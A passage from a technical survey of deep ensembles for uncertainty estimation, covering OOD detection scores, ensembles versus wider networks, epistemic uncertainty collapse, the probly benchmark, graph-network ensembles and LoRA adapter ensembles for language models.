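| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% |

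Mutual information, which measures only disagreement, did worse than the entropy of a single network. The ensemble's total entropy did better than the single network's, but the members' average entropy, which ignores disagreement, worked about as well.

Members can disagree strongly only if they are confident about different classes. On most of the OOD images, the members became uncertain, so they could not disagree much. Among images with equal average entropy, mutual information was again similar on in-distribution and OOD images.

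Two of the nine sets were exceptions. On textures, disagreement was slightly higher at a given average entropy, and total entropy beat average entropy. On ImageNet-O, mutual information was the best of the scores based on probabilities. ImageNet-O images were selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently, so the confidence of individual networks is a poor guide there. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for catching inputs on which single networks are confidently wrong.

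Xia and Bouganis offer another explanation of why ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks. Each member's uncertainty score is a detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging five detectors cancels some of them. Averaging should help any score in this way, so they also tried energy, defined as $-\ln\sum_k e^{f_k}$ for logits $f_k$. Energy averaged over the members gave the best results in the table. Differences between members can improve an averaged score even if the size of those differences is a poor score by itself.

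### One larger network in place of several

Abe and colleagues tested whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble by comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one residual network four times as wide. The two had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

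An ensemble's Brier score is better than its members' average score by the variance between their predictions. Abe and colleagues therefore conclude that the members' disagreement on an image is an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

The raw correlations exaggerate the similarity, because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18. Even if the three models' scores on each image were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.5. To control for this, Abe and colleagues kept the baseline but replaced the ensemble with a second single network, or the wide network with a second ensemble. They found no statistically significant difference in how the improvements were related. By this measure, an ensemble and a wide network resemble each other about as much as two ensembles or two single networks do.

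They also tested whether ensembles are unusually robust. Among single networks, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on shifted ones well, so researchers call a model "effectively robust" only if it does better on shifted images than this relationship predicts. Ensembles instead followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, NLL, Brier score and a calibration error based on squared gaps, as did ensembles of mixed architectures, Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO. With ordinary ECE, ensembles did somewhat better than expected on CIFAR-10.1, but not on CINIC-10 or ImageNetV2.

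If a larger network can match an ensemble, the choice depends on how much computation each needs. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared pairs of networks with larger single networks from the same family. They used five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, two families of efficient image classifiers, and tested selective prediction and the detection of unseen classes. At high levels of computation, the pairs did better than single networks that used the same number of operations per prediction. Pairing networks also improved results on out-of-distribution data more reliably than scaling up a single network did.

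Another advantage of an ensemble is that its second member need not process every input. A user who accepts or rejects predictions needs a more precise uncertainty score only near the threshold for acceptance. Xia and Bouganis run the first network on every input and the second only when the first one's uncertainty falls within a window around the threshold. If the window covers 15% of inputs on each side, the second network processes 30% of them, so each input requires 1.3 network evaluations on average instead of 2.

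With this method, a cascade of two EfficientNet-B2s could classify about as many ImageNet images at a 5% error rate as one EfficientNet-B4, using less than 30% of the operations. The saving applies to one chosen threshold, and far from that threshold the cascade behaves like a single B2. These comparisons exclude the computation used for training.

### Why averaging and widening can give the same answer

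Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a simplified network for which they can prove how ensembles and larger models compare. The model computes $D$ random features of an input, keeps those features fixed and learns only how to weight them:

$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1 g_1(x) + \theta_2 g_2(x) + \dots + \theta_D g_D(x)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

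Here $g_i(x)$ is the value of random feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its learned weight. The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more than $N$ features, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. Ensemble members are trained on the same data and differ only in their random features.

Under mild conditions on the features, Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction as one infinitely wide model on every input. The result does not hold for models with fewer features than examples, because averaging those has an effect similar to regularisation. With a small penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights, the predictions of the average and the infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times $\lambda$.

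Since the average prediction is $h_\infty$, the variance between members is

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

In this model, disagreement therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model became infinitely wide, which is close to what Abe and colleagues observed in image classifiers. It may or may not also measure what the data leave undetermined. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance becomes

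$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D-N-1}\; r^2(x)$$

where $\lVert h_\infty \rVert$ measures the complexity of the fitted function and $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of how little the training data determine the prediction at $x$. Disagreement then has both meanings. With other features, including the ReLU features common in neural networks, it can depend on $x$ in ways that $r^2(x)$ does not. In an example with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the two differed substantially.

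The Gaussian formula also lets us compare an ensemble with a single model that has the same total number of features. With 100 training examples, averaging four members with 200 features each gives a variance proportional to 1/396, while a single model with 800 features has a variance proportional to 1/699, so the single model is more stable. With 2,000 features per member, the figures are 1/7,596 and 1/7,899, so the choice hardly matters.

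Real networks learn their features, which these models cannot do. Still, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of small neural networks predicted California house prices about as well as single networks with the same number of parameters. The EfficientNet results are a reason not to assume that this holds for large image classifiers.

### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

According to the Gaussian formula, widening the members reduces their disagreement even if the data stay the same. With 100 examples, increasing the number of features from 200 to 1,100 divides the variance by about ten.

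Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found a similar effect in trained networks. They trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks, varying the width and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, even though larger networks might be expected to disagree more because they can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low for wide networks with few training images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to be highest.

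Kirsch proposes an explanation based on ensembles whose members are themselves groups of networks. By the chain rule for mutual information, the disagreement among all the networks is the disagreement between the groups' average predictions plus the disagreement within groups. As the groups grow, their averages all approach the expected prediction of a randomly trained network, so the disagreement between groups falls to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The individual networks still differ as much as before, but the remaining disagreement is all within groups.

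Kirsch trained ten groups of networks on only four points from a curve and increased the size of each group from one network to 64. Disagreement between groups fell along the whole curve, including the gaps between training points. Groups of decision trees gave the same result, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

The CIFAR-10 test with 24 residual networks is harder to interpret because the number of groups fell as their size grew, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. (Kirsch's text describes the networks as Wide-ResNet-28-1s, but a caption calls them ResNet-50s.) Averaging 12 networks divides the variance between groups by 12. Measuring disagreement with only two groups also underestimates it by half on average, compared with 4% for 24 groups. For small disagreements, the two effects together would reduce mutual information about 23-fold, with only a factor of 12 due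 to averaging. The smaller number of groups may also explain part of the decline in OOD detection. The curve experiment avoids this problem because it always used ten groups.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may also act as an average of many internal predictors. Each layer adds up contributions from many units, and image networks often average features over all positions in the image. If so, two wide networks would agree for the same reason that two large groups do.

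Kirsch relates this idea to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of infinitely wide networks in which training supposedly leads to the same predictor from every random start. This is exactly true only if the networks' initial outputs are zero. Otherwise, part of each network's random initial function remains in its predictions away from the training data, so the members still disagree there. Kirsch presents internal averaging as a hypothesis and accepts that other explanations could fit the results.

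### Less disagreement can still rank inputs well

Kirsch also trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks of different widths on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

| Width | Accuracy | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
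| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half from the narrowest to the widest networks, and the gap between clothing and digits shrank from 0.188 to 0.100. OOD detection nevertheless improved slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a smaller gap need not lower it. Disagreement also fell by a larger factor on digits than on clothing: the narrowest networks disagreed 5.7 times as much on clothing as on digits, and the widest 11.5 times as much.

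In the Gaussian formula, width affects only the factor in front of $r^2(x)$, so it changes the size of the disagreement but not the ranking of inputs. A threshold on the disagreement, however, needs to be set again for each model. If an operator sends every input with a mutual information above 0.1 to a human and then replaces the networks with wider ones, far fewer unfamiliar inputs may reach the human.

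The ranking of inputs by disagreement can fail, as well as the magnitude of disagreement. Fellaji and Pennerath trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers. Mutual information detected the OOD images well when the networks were large and had plenty of data. For large networks with little data, and for small networks with plenty, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the members disagreed more on CIFAR-10 images than on house numbers. Fellaji and Pennerath do not know why. The large networks with little data may have been undertrained, because every run lasted the same number of epochs and runs with fewer images therefore took fewer steps.

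More members do not necessarily make disagreement better at finding errors. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, analyse a two-class model in which member $m$ returns the logit

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

where $y$ is the true label (+1 or −1), $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence, $u$ is an error that all members share and $\varepsilon_m$ is the member's own error. The members' own errors have a standard deviation of $\tau_0$ on ordinary inputs and a larger one, $\tau_1$, on shifted inputs. The shared error has a standard deviation of $s$ on both.

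Averaging many members cancels their own errors but leaves the shared error. The scatter between members reveals only the size of the part that cancels. For an ensemble that averages logits, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that once the average logit is known, learning the scatter changes the probability of error by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

With $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, the limit is 0.22 for three members and 0.022 for 30. Adding members makes the estimate of the scatter more precise but also makes the scatter matter less.

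Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members that average probabilities, with a reviewer who can check 10% of cases. Choosing cases by mutual information caught a share of the errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower than choosing by total entropy did. But they assume that the shared error is no larger on shifted inputs. If unfamiliar inputs increase both the shared error and the scatter, disagreement can stay informative however many members the ensemble has. They tested no trained networks, so their result shows how disagreement can fail but not how often it does.

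### Extracting members from one trained network

If wide networks do average internally, it might be possible to separate the parts and measure their disagreement. Kirsch tried this by extracting ten members from a digit classifier 64 times the base width. Each member uses the trained weights unchanged but has its own masks for the rows and columns of every weight matrix. A weight remains only if the masks keep both its row and its column. An optimiser adjusts the masks to keep the training loss low while making them differ as much as possible between members.

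The extracted members disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, and their mutual information detected clothing almost as well as that of an ensemble of narrower networks. But the entropy of their average prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy.

This is useful if one wants an ensemble but has only one trained network. It is weaker evidence that the original network was an average of hidden members, because the masks are optimised to differ, which may itself create the disagreement. The comparison also used wide networks, which disagree much less than narrow ones. Separately trained networks of this width had a mutual information of 0.0104 on digits, about a quarter of that of the narrowest networks. Matching them with a single trained network saves nine training runs but does not restore the disagreement lost through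 widening.

For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a method that requires no further training. These networks usually average features over all positions before the output layer. Kirsch removed the averaging, so that each region of the image received its own class prediction, and treated the regions as ensemble members. A 7 × 7 grid gives 49 members.

Kirsch tested selective prediction on ImageNetV2, with mixed results. For the ResNet-based models, disagreement across the largest grid generally separated good predictions from bad ones better than the original network's entropy, but calibration was worse. After temperature scaling, the advantage in accuracy and NLL remained only among predictions with low uncertainty. For MaxViT, a vision transformer, ordinary mutual information did worse than the original entropy, and Kirsch got better results by giving more weight to regions with larger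 logits. Regions can also disagree because they contain different things, such as a dog in one corner and grass in another, and this disagreement has little to do with what the training data left undetermined.

### Whether shared errors shrink faster

Collapsing disagreement would matter less if the errors that members share shrank even faster. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured both in models that predict the next token of a text. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the true probabilities. Then

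$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E)$$

The left side is the loss that a better model could avoid. The first term on the right is the gain from combining the members, which depends on their disagreement. The second term is the avoidable loss that remains in the ensemble, including errors that all its members share.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models of similar size and trained small character-level models of their own. Disagreement fell slowly as the number of parameters $N$ grew, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The remaining avoidable loss fell faster in every family. In one family the exponents were 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for the remaining loss, so ten times as many parameters would reduce disagreement by 31% and the remaining loss by 42%. If combining members removed 20% of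 the avoidable loss at the smaller size, it would remove about 23% at the larger.

Disagreement can shrink in absolute terms while accounting for a growing share of the models' error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that as the total number of parameters grows, several models become more competitive with one larger model that has the same total. This differs from the random-feature theory, in which the two become equivalent.

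The growing share depends partly on $E$, which nobody can measure directly. If the estimate of $E$ is too high, the remaining loss appears to fall faster than it does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the fits over a range of plausible values of $E$, and found similar trends when they estimated the avoidable loss by comparing the models with a reference model.

Once the character models had about 25 bytes of training text per parameter, more data hardly changed the disagreement. If disagreement measured only what the models would learn from more data, it should have kept falling.

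## Comparisons across methods and tasks

Many of the tests described so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with a few others, and each paper uses its own networks, datasets and scores. Benchmarks that run many methods under one protocol are easier to interpret, but their designers still have to decide how to score each method and how much computation to allow it.

### How deep ensembles became the standard

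Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared single networks (with and without temperature scaling), Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and variational Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for every weight. They corrupted test images with blur, noise and similar distortions at five levels of severity, and measured accuracy and calibration at each.

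Deep ensembles degraded the least as the corruption got worse, and dropout generally did worse than ensembles under shift. Temperature scaling corrects confidence on ordinary images but could still leave networks confidently wrong on corrupted ones. Calibration on ordinary images was therefore a poor guide to calibration under shift. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this study and one by Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) with making deep ensembles the standard for judging other methods.

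### Recalibrating before comparing

Ashukha and colleagues (2020) found that common scores on ordinary test data exaggerate the benefit of ensembles unless researchers recalibrate every method first. Suppose two methods are each right on 80% of inputs in a two-class task, but one always reports a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.85. Their negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) are 0.640 and 0.509, so the second looks much better. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single easily fitted parameter for each method, can bring both confidences to 0.80, and then both NLLs are 0.500.

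An ensemble gets some of this correction automatically, because averaging never raises confidence above the members' average:

$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_{m,k}$$

Averaging the members' predictions never gives a confidence above the members' average confidence, because each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class. Lower confidence improves calibration if the members are overconfident but worsens it if they are already calibrated. For example, if members have 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, their averaged prediction might have 77% confidence and be right 83% of the time, which makes it underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, therefore recommend calibrating the averaged prediction, even if the members have already been temperature-scaled.

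These corrections matter most on data similar to the training data. They have less effect on Ovadia and colleagues' case for ensembles under distribution shift, because a temperature that suits clean images may not suit corrupted ones, and because their comparison already included temperature scaling.

### Ratings in two surveys

In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg sort methods along two axes. The first is how a method produces its range of predictions: from separate members, from weights sampled from an approximate posterior, or from a formula that needs only one pass. The second is how much of the network this involves: a single deterministic network, a shared trunk with a separate last layer, or the full network. The methods that reach several low-loss regions all use separate members across the full network.

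The methods are also rated high, medium or low for OOD detection and calibration. "High" means comparable to deep ensembles, "medium" means below deep ensembles but clearly better than using a single network's highest softmax probability, and "low" means close to or below that baseline. Deep ensembles are rated high on both measures, sub-ensembles medium on both and BatchEnsemble low on both. Last-layer ensembles and TreeNets are rated together, as low to medium for OOD detection and medium for calibration.

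Gillis and Trappenberg inferred the ratings in five rows, including those for sub-ensembles and last-layer ensembles, from the methods' structure because direct tests were limited, and they warn against reading too much into them. The other ratings draw on studies with different architectures, datasets and shifts. The ratings are also inconsistent in places. Credal deep ensembles rate "medium plus", below ordinary deep ensembles, although the survey describes them as an improvement.

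A single rating per method also hides the choice of branching point. In the *NeuroTrails* experiments, members with long heads disagreed far more often than members with short ones, so one rating probably cannot describe both.

He and colleagues classify methods by whether they address uncertainty in the data, the model or both. This is useful if one source dominates in an application. However, their comparison table puts network, bootstrap and hyperparameter ensembles in a single row, with broad coverage as the advantage and high computation as the drawback, so it is little help in choosing between them.

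### The probly benchmark

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a benchmark that measures many of these methods directly. They used their software package, probly, to test 23 methods on selective prediction and OOD detection, and ran active-learning experiments. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 20 epochs. The ensembles had ten members, and they averaged the results over three runs.

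The table shows selected results. The "Selective" column gives accuracy averaged over shares of declined cases from none to nearly all, declining the cases with the highest total uncertainty first. The other columns give the AUROC for detecting OOD images that are similar or dissimilar to the training classes, using each method's measure of epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around one network's trained weights.

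| Method | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
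| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Ten linear heads | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble, credal score | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

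Only the deep ensemble beat the single network in every column of the table, and it did so with both scores. The improvement was small for selective prediction and for similar ImageNet classes. All the ImageNet members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning, so the improvement may be larger when members start from independent weights.

The last two rows use the same ten trained networks but score OOD images differently, the first by mutual information and the second by the credal score that CreDRO also uses. On dissimilar CIFAR-10 images, switching from mutual information to the credal score raised the AUROC by 0.024, more than the 0.016 gained by using ten networks instead of one.

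A poor choice of score can reduce performance more. Hofman and colleagues also tried a disagreement measure that compares the probability each member gives to its own predicted class with the probability it gives to the ensemble's. The measure is zero whenever every member predicts the same class, even if one is 90% confident and another 60%. With it, the deep ensemble's AUROC on similar CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.901 to 0.799.

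The benchmark's "SubEnsemble" has ten linear heads, each only an output layer, so its results are weak evidence about sub-ensembles with deeper heads. On CIFAR-10, disagreement between the heads detected OOD images no better than chance, which fits the earlier argument that linear heads on the same features converge to one solution. Selective prediction still worked adequately because it used total entropy, which does not depend on disagreement.

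On ImageNet, the heads did poorly at selective prediction mostly because images were ranked by entropy. Ranking them by the highest averaged probability instead would raise the result from 0.902 to about 0.925, close to the single network. This is an exception to the claim by Hofman and colleagues that the choice of measure is nearly irrelevant for selective prediction.

A related problem is that recalibration by temperature scaling, which makes comparisons of NLL fairer, can change rankings by entropy. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, yet it lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914, so it must have changed the order in which the images were declined. Suppose one prediction is split evenly between two of 1,000 classes, giving an entropy of 0.69, and another puts 0.99 on one class and spreads 0.01 over the rest, giving 0.13. Dividing the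 logits by 1.5 leaves the first entropy at 0.69 but raises the second to 2.8, because the 999 small probabilities grow. This reverses their order by entropy but not by confidence, since the second prediction still has the higher top probability, 0.68 against 0.50.

BatchEnsemble performed about as well as the single network on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNet, which supports its low rating for OOD detection. However, its members' vectors started close to one another, as in the test by Zamyatin and colleagues, so the benchmark did not test random initial signs. SNGP did worse than the single network in every column, although Gillis and Trappenberg rate it medium to high.

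The active-learning results depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's accuracy averaged 84.3% over the labelling rounds, compared with 81.5% for a single network that requested labels for examples whose top two predicted classes were closest. But the ensemble did about as well as that single network even when it chose examples at random, so much of its advantage came from better predictions rather than better choices of examples. On a synthetic five-class tabular dataset, a single network that chose examples at random averaged 87.5%, while the deep ensemble averaged 85.7% when it chose by total entropy and 78.3% by mutual information.

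Hofman and colleagues also used images that several people had labelled, treating the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. The true probability of every class lay between the lowest and highest predictions from ten networks for 4% of mouse bone images, 27% of magnetic resonance images and 31% of synthetic shapes. The range of predictions was therefore usually too narrow to include the true probabilities, even without any shift in the data.

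### Deep ensembles on graphs

Methods that work on images may not work on other kinds of data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested five-member ensembles on eight datasets of connected items, such as roads and molecules. The networks use message passing, which repeatedly updates the features of each item, or node, using those of its neighbours.

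The clearest failure was on a road network, where the task was to predict traffic speeds at unmeasured points. A baseline that predicts the training data's mean and variance everywhere had an NLL of 1.37. A single graph network scored 2.51 and the ensemble 2.39, even though their typical errors were smaller than the baseline's (13.5 and 13.6, compared with 16.4). Both were badly overconfident. A Bayesian graph network scored 1.32, and a Gaussian process designed for graphs scored 0.98.

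On all six datasets in the main comparison, the ensemble had a better NLL than the trivial baseline but was only slightly better than a single network. For classification, it gave the true labels less than 1% more probability, compared with about 20% more on well-known image benchmarks. For regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Calibration got worse on two of the three regression datasets. Under a shift to more densely connected parts of the graph, the gains stayed below 3%.

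Vieira and colleagues tested where the regression gains came from by keeping the ensemble's averaged predictions but replacing its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The NLL hardly changed on two of the three datasets, so the gains there came from slightly more accurate predictions, and disagreement among members contributed almost nothing.

Their explanation is that message passing makes neighbouring predictions similar. They measure smoothness by an energy, the sum of squared differences between predictions at connected nodes. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, then

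$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\big(f(v)\big) \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $f(v)$ is a member's prediction at node $v$, $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that can fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when unlabelled nodes are better connected to labelled ones.

In a row of three connected nodes with labels of 0 and 2 at the ends, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 1, which gives an energy of 2. An ensemble member that predicts $1+d$ has an energy of $2+2d^2$. If the average energy cannot exceed 2.5, the average of $d^2$, and therefore the variance, cannot exceed 0.25. The formula gives the same limit with $\lambda = 2$. A network that ignores the connections is not trained to keep its energy low, so its members can disagree more.

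The largest gain came on a dataset where neighbouring nodes often have different values, as this explanation predicts. But the theorem does not guarantee that trained graph networks have low energy. It also cannot explain why a Bayesian network with the same type of architecture did better than the ensemble on the road data. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members learn nearly the same function, while the Bayesian network's sampled weights give more varied predictions.

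### Rankings at equal cost

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched compute, because an ensemble of $M$ networks gets much of its apparent advantage from $M$ times the training. The probly benchmark does not match compute. On ImageNet, its single models took about 3 hours to train and its ensemble methods about 25.

The number of members an ensemble can have depends on which resource is limited. Suppose the limit is twice what one network uses, and the trunk accounts for 90% of both the computation and the parameters. A deep ensemble can have two members whichever resource is limited. A sub-ensemble can have 11 heads if the limit is on storage or prediction, since $0.9 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2$, but only three if the limit is on training, because each new head still needs forward passes through the frozen trunk. BatchEnsemble could store about 40 members at the storage overhead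 per member in the original ResNet-32 experiment, but a limit on computation would allow only two. Comparing every method with the same number of members doesn't show these differences.

A deep ensemble is not an option when memory can hold little more than one network. Among the remaining methods in the probly table, DDU was best in all three CIFAR-10 tests. On ImageNet, it was best only for selective prediction, where it beat the single network by 0.001. Temperature scaling was best on similar images and the Laplace approximation on dissimilar ones. Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU as the efficient alternative to a deep ensemble, but its AUROC of 0.681 on similar ImageNet classes is a reason to test it on the intended data first.

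A limit of about one forward pass at prediction time also rules out BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Neither method led any column, so the leaders stay the same. Dropout used 100 passes per image, ten times as many as the deep ensemble, but still did worse than a single network in five of the six columns.

An ensemble of ten networks should be compared with a single network given the same total training compute, which could be a larger network or the best of ten runs. The benchmark includes neither. In the graph study, the best of several single networks sometimes came close to the ensemble's NLL. Someone with enough compute for five training runs but only one forward pass per prediction may therefore lose little by keeping the network with the best validation score.

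Memory and speed limits also separate σN-Ens, Packed-Ensembles and the deep ensemble, which nearly tied in the earlier CIFAR-100 comparison of four-member ensembles. A limit of 25 million parameters excludes the deep ensemble, and adding a minimum speed of 6,000 images per second excludes σN-Ens as well. BatchEnsemble and Masksembles meet the parameter limit but are even slower than σN-Ens, so they make sense only when storage is limited and slower inference is acceptable.

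## Ensembles of language models and reward models

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, takes so much computation that few people can do it five times. Most language-model ensembles therefore start from a single pretrained model, and their members differ only in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on a particular task. Storage is also a problem. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) notes that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters takes up 25 gigabytes, so five fine-tuned copies would need 125 gigabytes.

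### Adapter ensembles

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model without changing its pretrained weights. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it learns a correction called an adapter:

$$W_m = W + \alpha B_m A_m$$

$B_m$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A_m$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ parameters, which is a small number because the rank $r$ is small. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, while its rank-8 adapter has 80,000. Wang and colleagues build an ensemble from adapters as follows.

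1. Load the pretrained model and freeze its weights.
2. Attach adapters to two of the matrices in every attention layer, where the model combines information from different words. Start $A_m$ at random and $B_m$ at zero, so that every member begins with the pretrained model's predictions.
3. Train only the adapters on the task, with a new random seed for $A_m$ and for the order of the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $M$ sets of adapters. The default is five.
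5. To answer a question, run the model once with each set and average the probabilities.

Each set of adapters takes up 30 megabytes and loads in a tenth of a second. An ensemble of five still needs five forward passes, because the adapters change the activations from the first layer onwards.

On six sets of multiple-choice questions, an ensemble of five adapters was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, but it could still be badly overconfident. On science and engineering questions with only 411 training examples, it was right 41% of the time and had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 4.04, which is worse than the 1.39 from giving all four options equal probability. Very strong weight decay on $B_m$ prevented such high NLLs, and combining it with the ensemble gave the best NLL. An ensemble of output layers on the frozen model was less accurate than the adapter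 ensemble on all six datasets (52% against 83% on common-sense questions, for example).

Wang and colleagues also tested the ensembles on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Ensembling improved NLL and calibration on these subjects, but in two of three tests, using the models' confidence to detect the unfamiliar questions gave an AUROC of about 0.5 or lower. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to answer these questions too, since their accuracy on them rose during fine-tuning. If so, a low AUROC is not necessarily a failure, because a model should not be uncertain about questions it can answer just because their subject is new.

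*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared adapter ensembles with single-adapter methods on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, every method fine-tuned the model on elementary science questions.

| Method | ECE, same dataset | ECE, other school science | ECE, college chemistry | ECE, college physics | NLL, college chemistry |
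|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 0.098 | 0.145 | 0.325 | 0.384 | 1.91 |
| Adapter ensemble | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.189 | 0.268 | 1.40 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.145 | 0.132 | 1.27 |
| BLoB | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.148 | 0.123 | 1.23 |
| DALorRA | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.146 | 0.155 | 1.25 |

BLoB learns a Gaussian distribution over an adapter's weights during training. DALorRA, the paper's own method, learns a probability of keeping each of the $r$ rank-one matrices that sum to $BA$, then averages predictions over ten random selections of these matrices.

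In all ten of the paper's comparisons, the ensemble had a lower ECE than a single adapter but a higher ECE than BLoB. The ensemble's main strength was accuracy, where it led on four of the six datasets that matched its training data. On college chemistry, it was right about half the time, but its NLL was no better than that of assigning every answer equal probability. The paper did not test a temperature-scaled adapter, which might have closed much of the calibration gap on familiar data.

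Adapter ensembles may be well calibrated partly because training fewer weights limits overconfidence, and not only because their members disagree. In most of the experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single adapter was already better calibrated than an explicit ensemble of 16 networks, and raising the adapter's rank too far could make calibration worse.

The adapters can also differ in more than their seeds. The five adapters in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) modify different matrices, have ranks from 4 to 16, use different learning rates and train on different bootstrap samples. Their disagreement is meant to measure how much an answer depends on fine-tuning choices that the data cannot determine.

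### How much disagreement shared pretraining removes

Adapters inherit the errors of the pretrained model, much as the heads of a sub-ensemble inherit those of their trunk. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this removes. They copied their small character-level models partway through training and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. If $b$ is the amount of training data used before the split and $T$ the total, the share of disagreement lost, compared with two fully separate runs, was roughly

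$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Two models that share the first half of training lose about 63% of their disagreement, but sharing saves only a quarter of the computation needed to train the pair.

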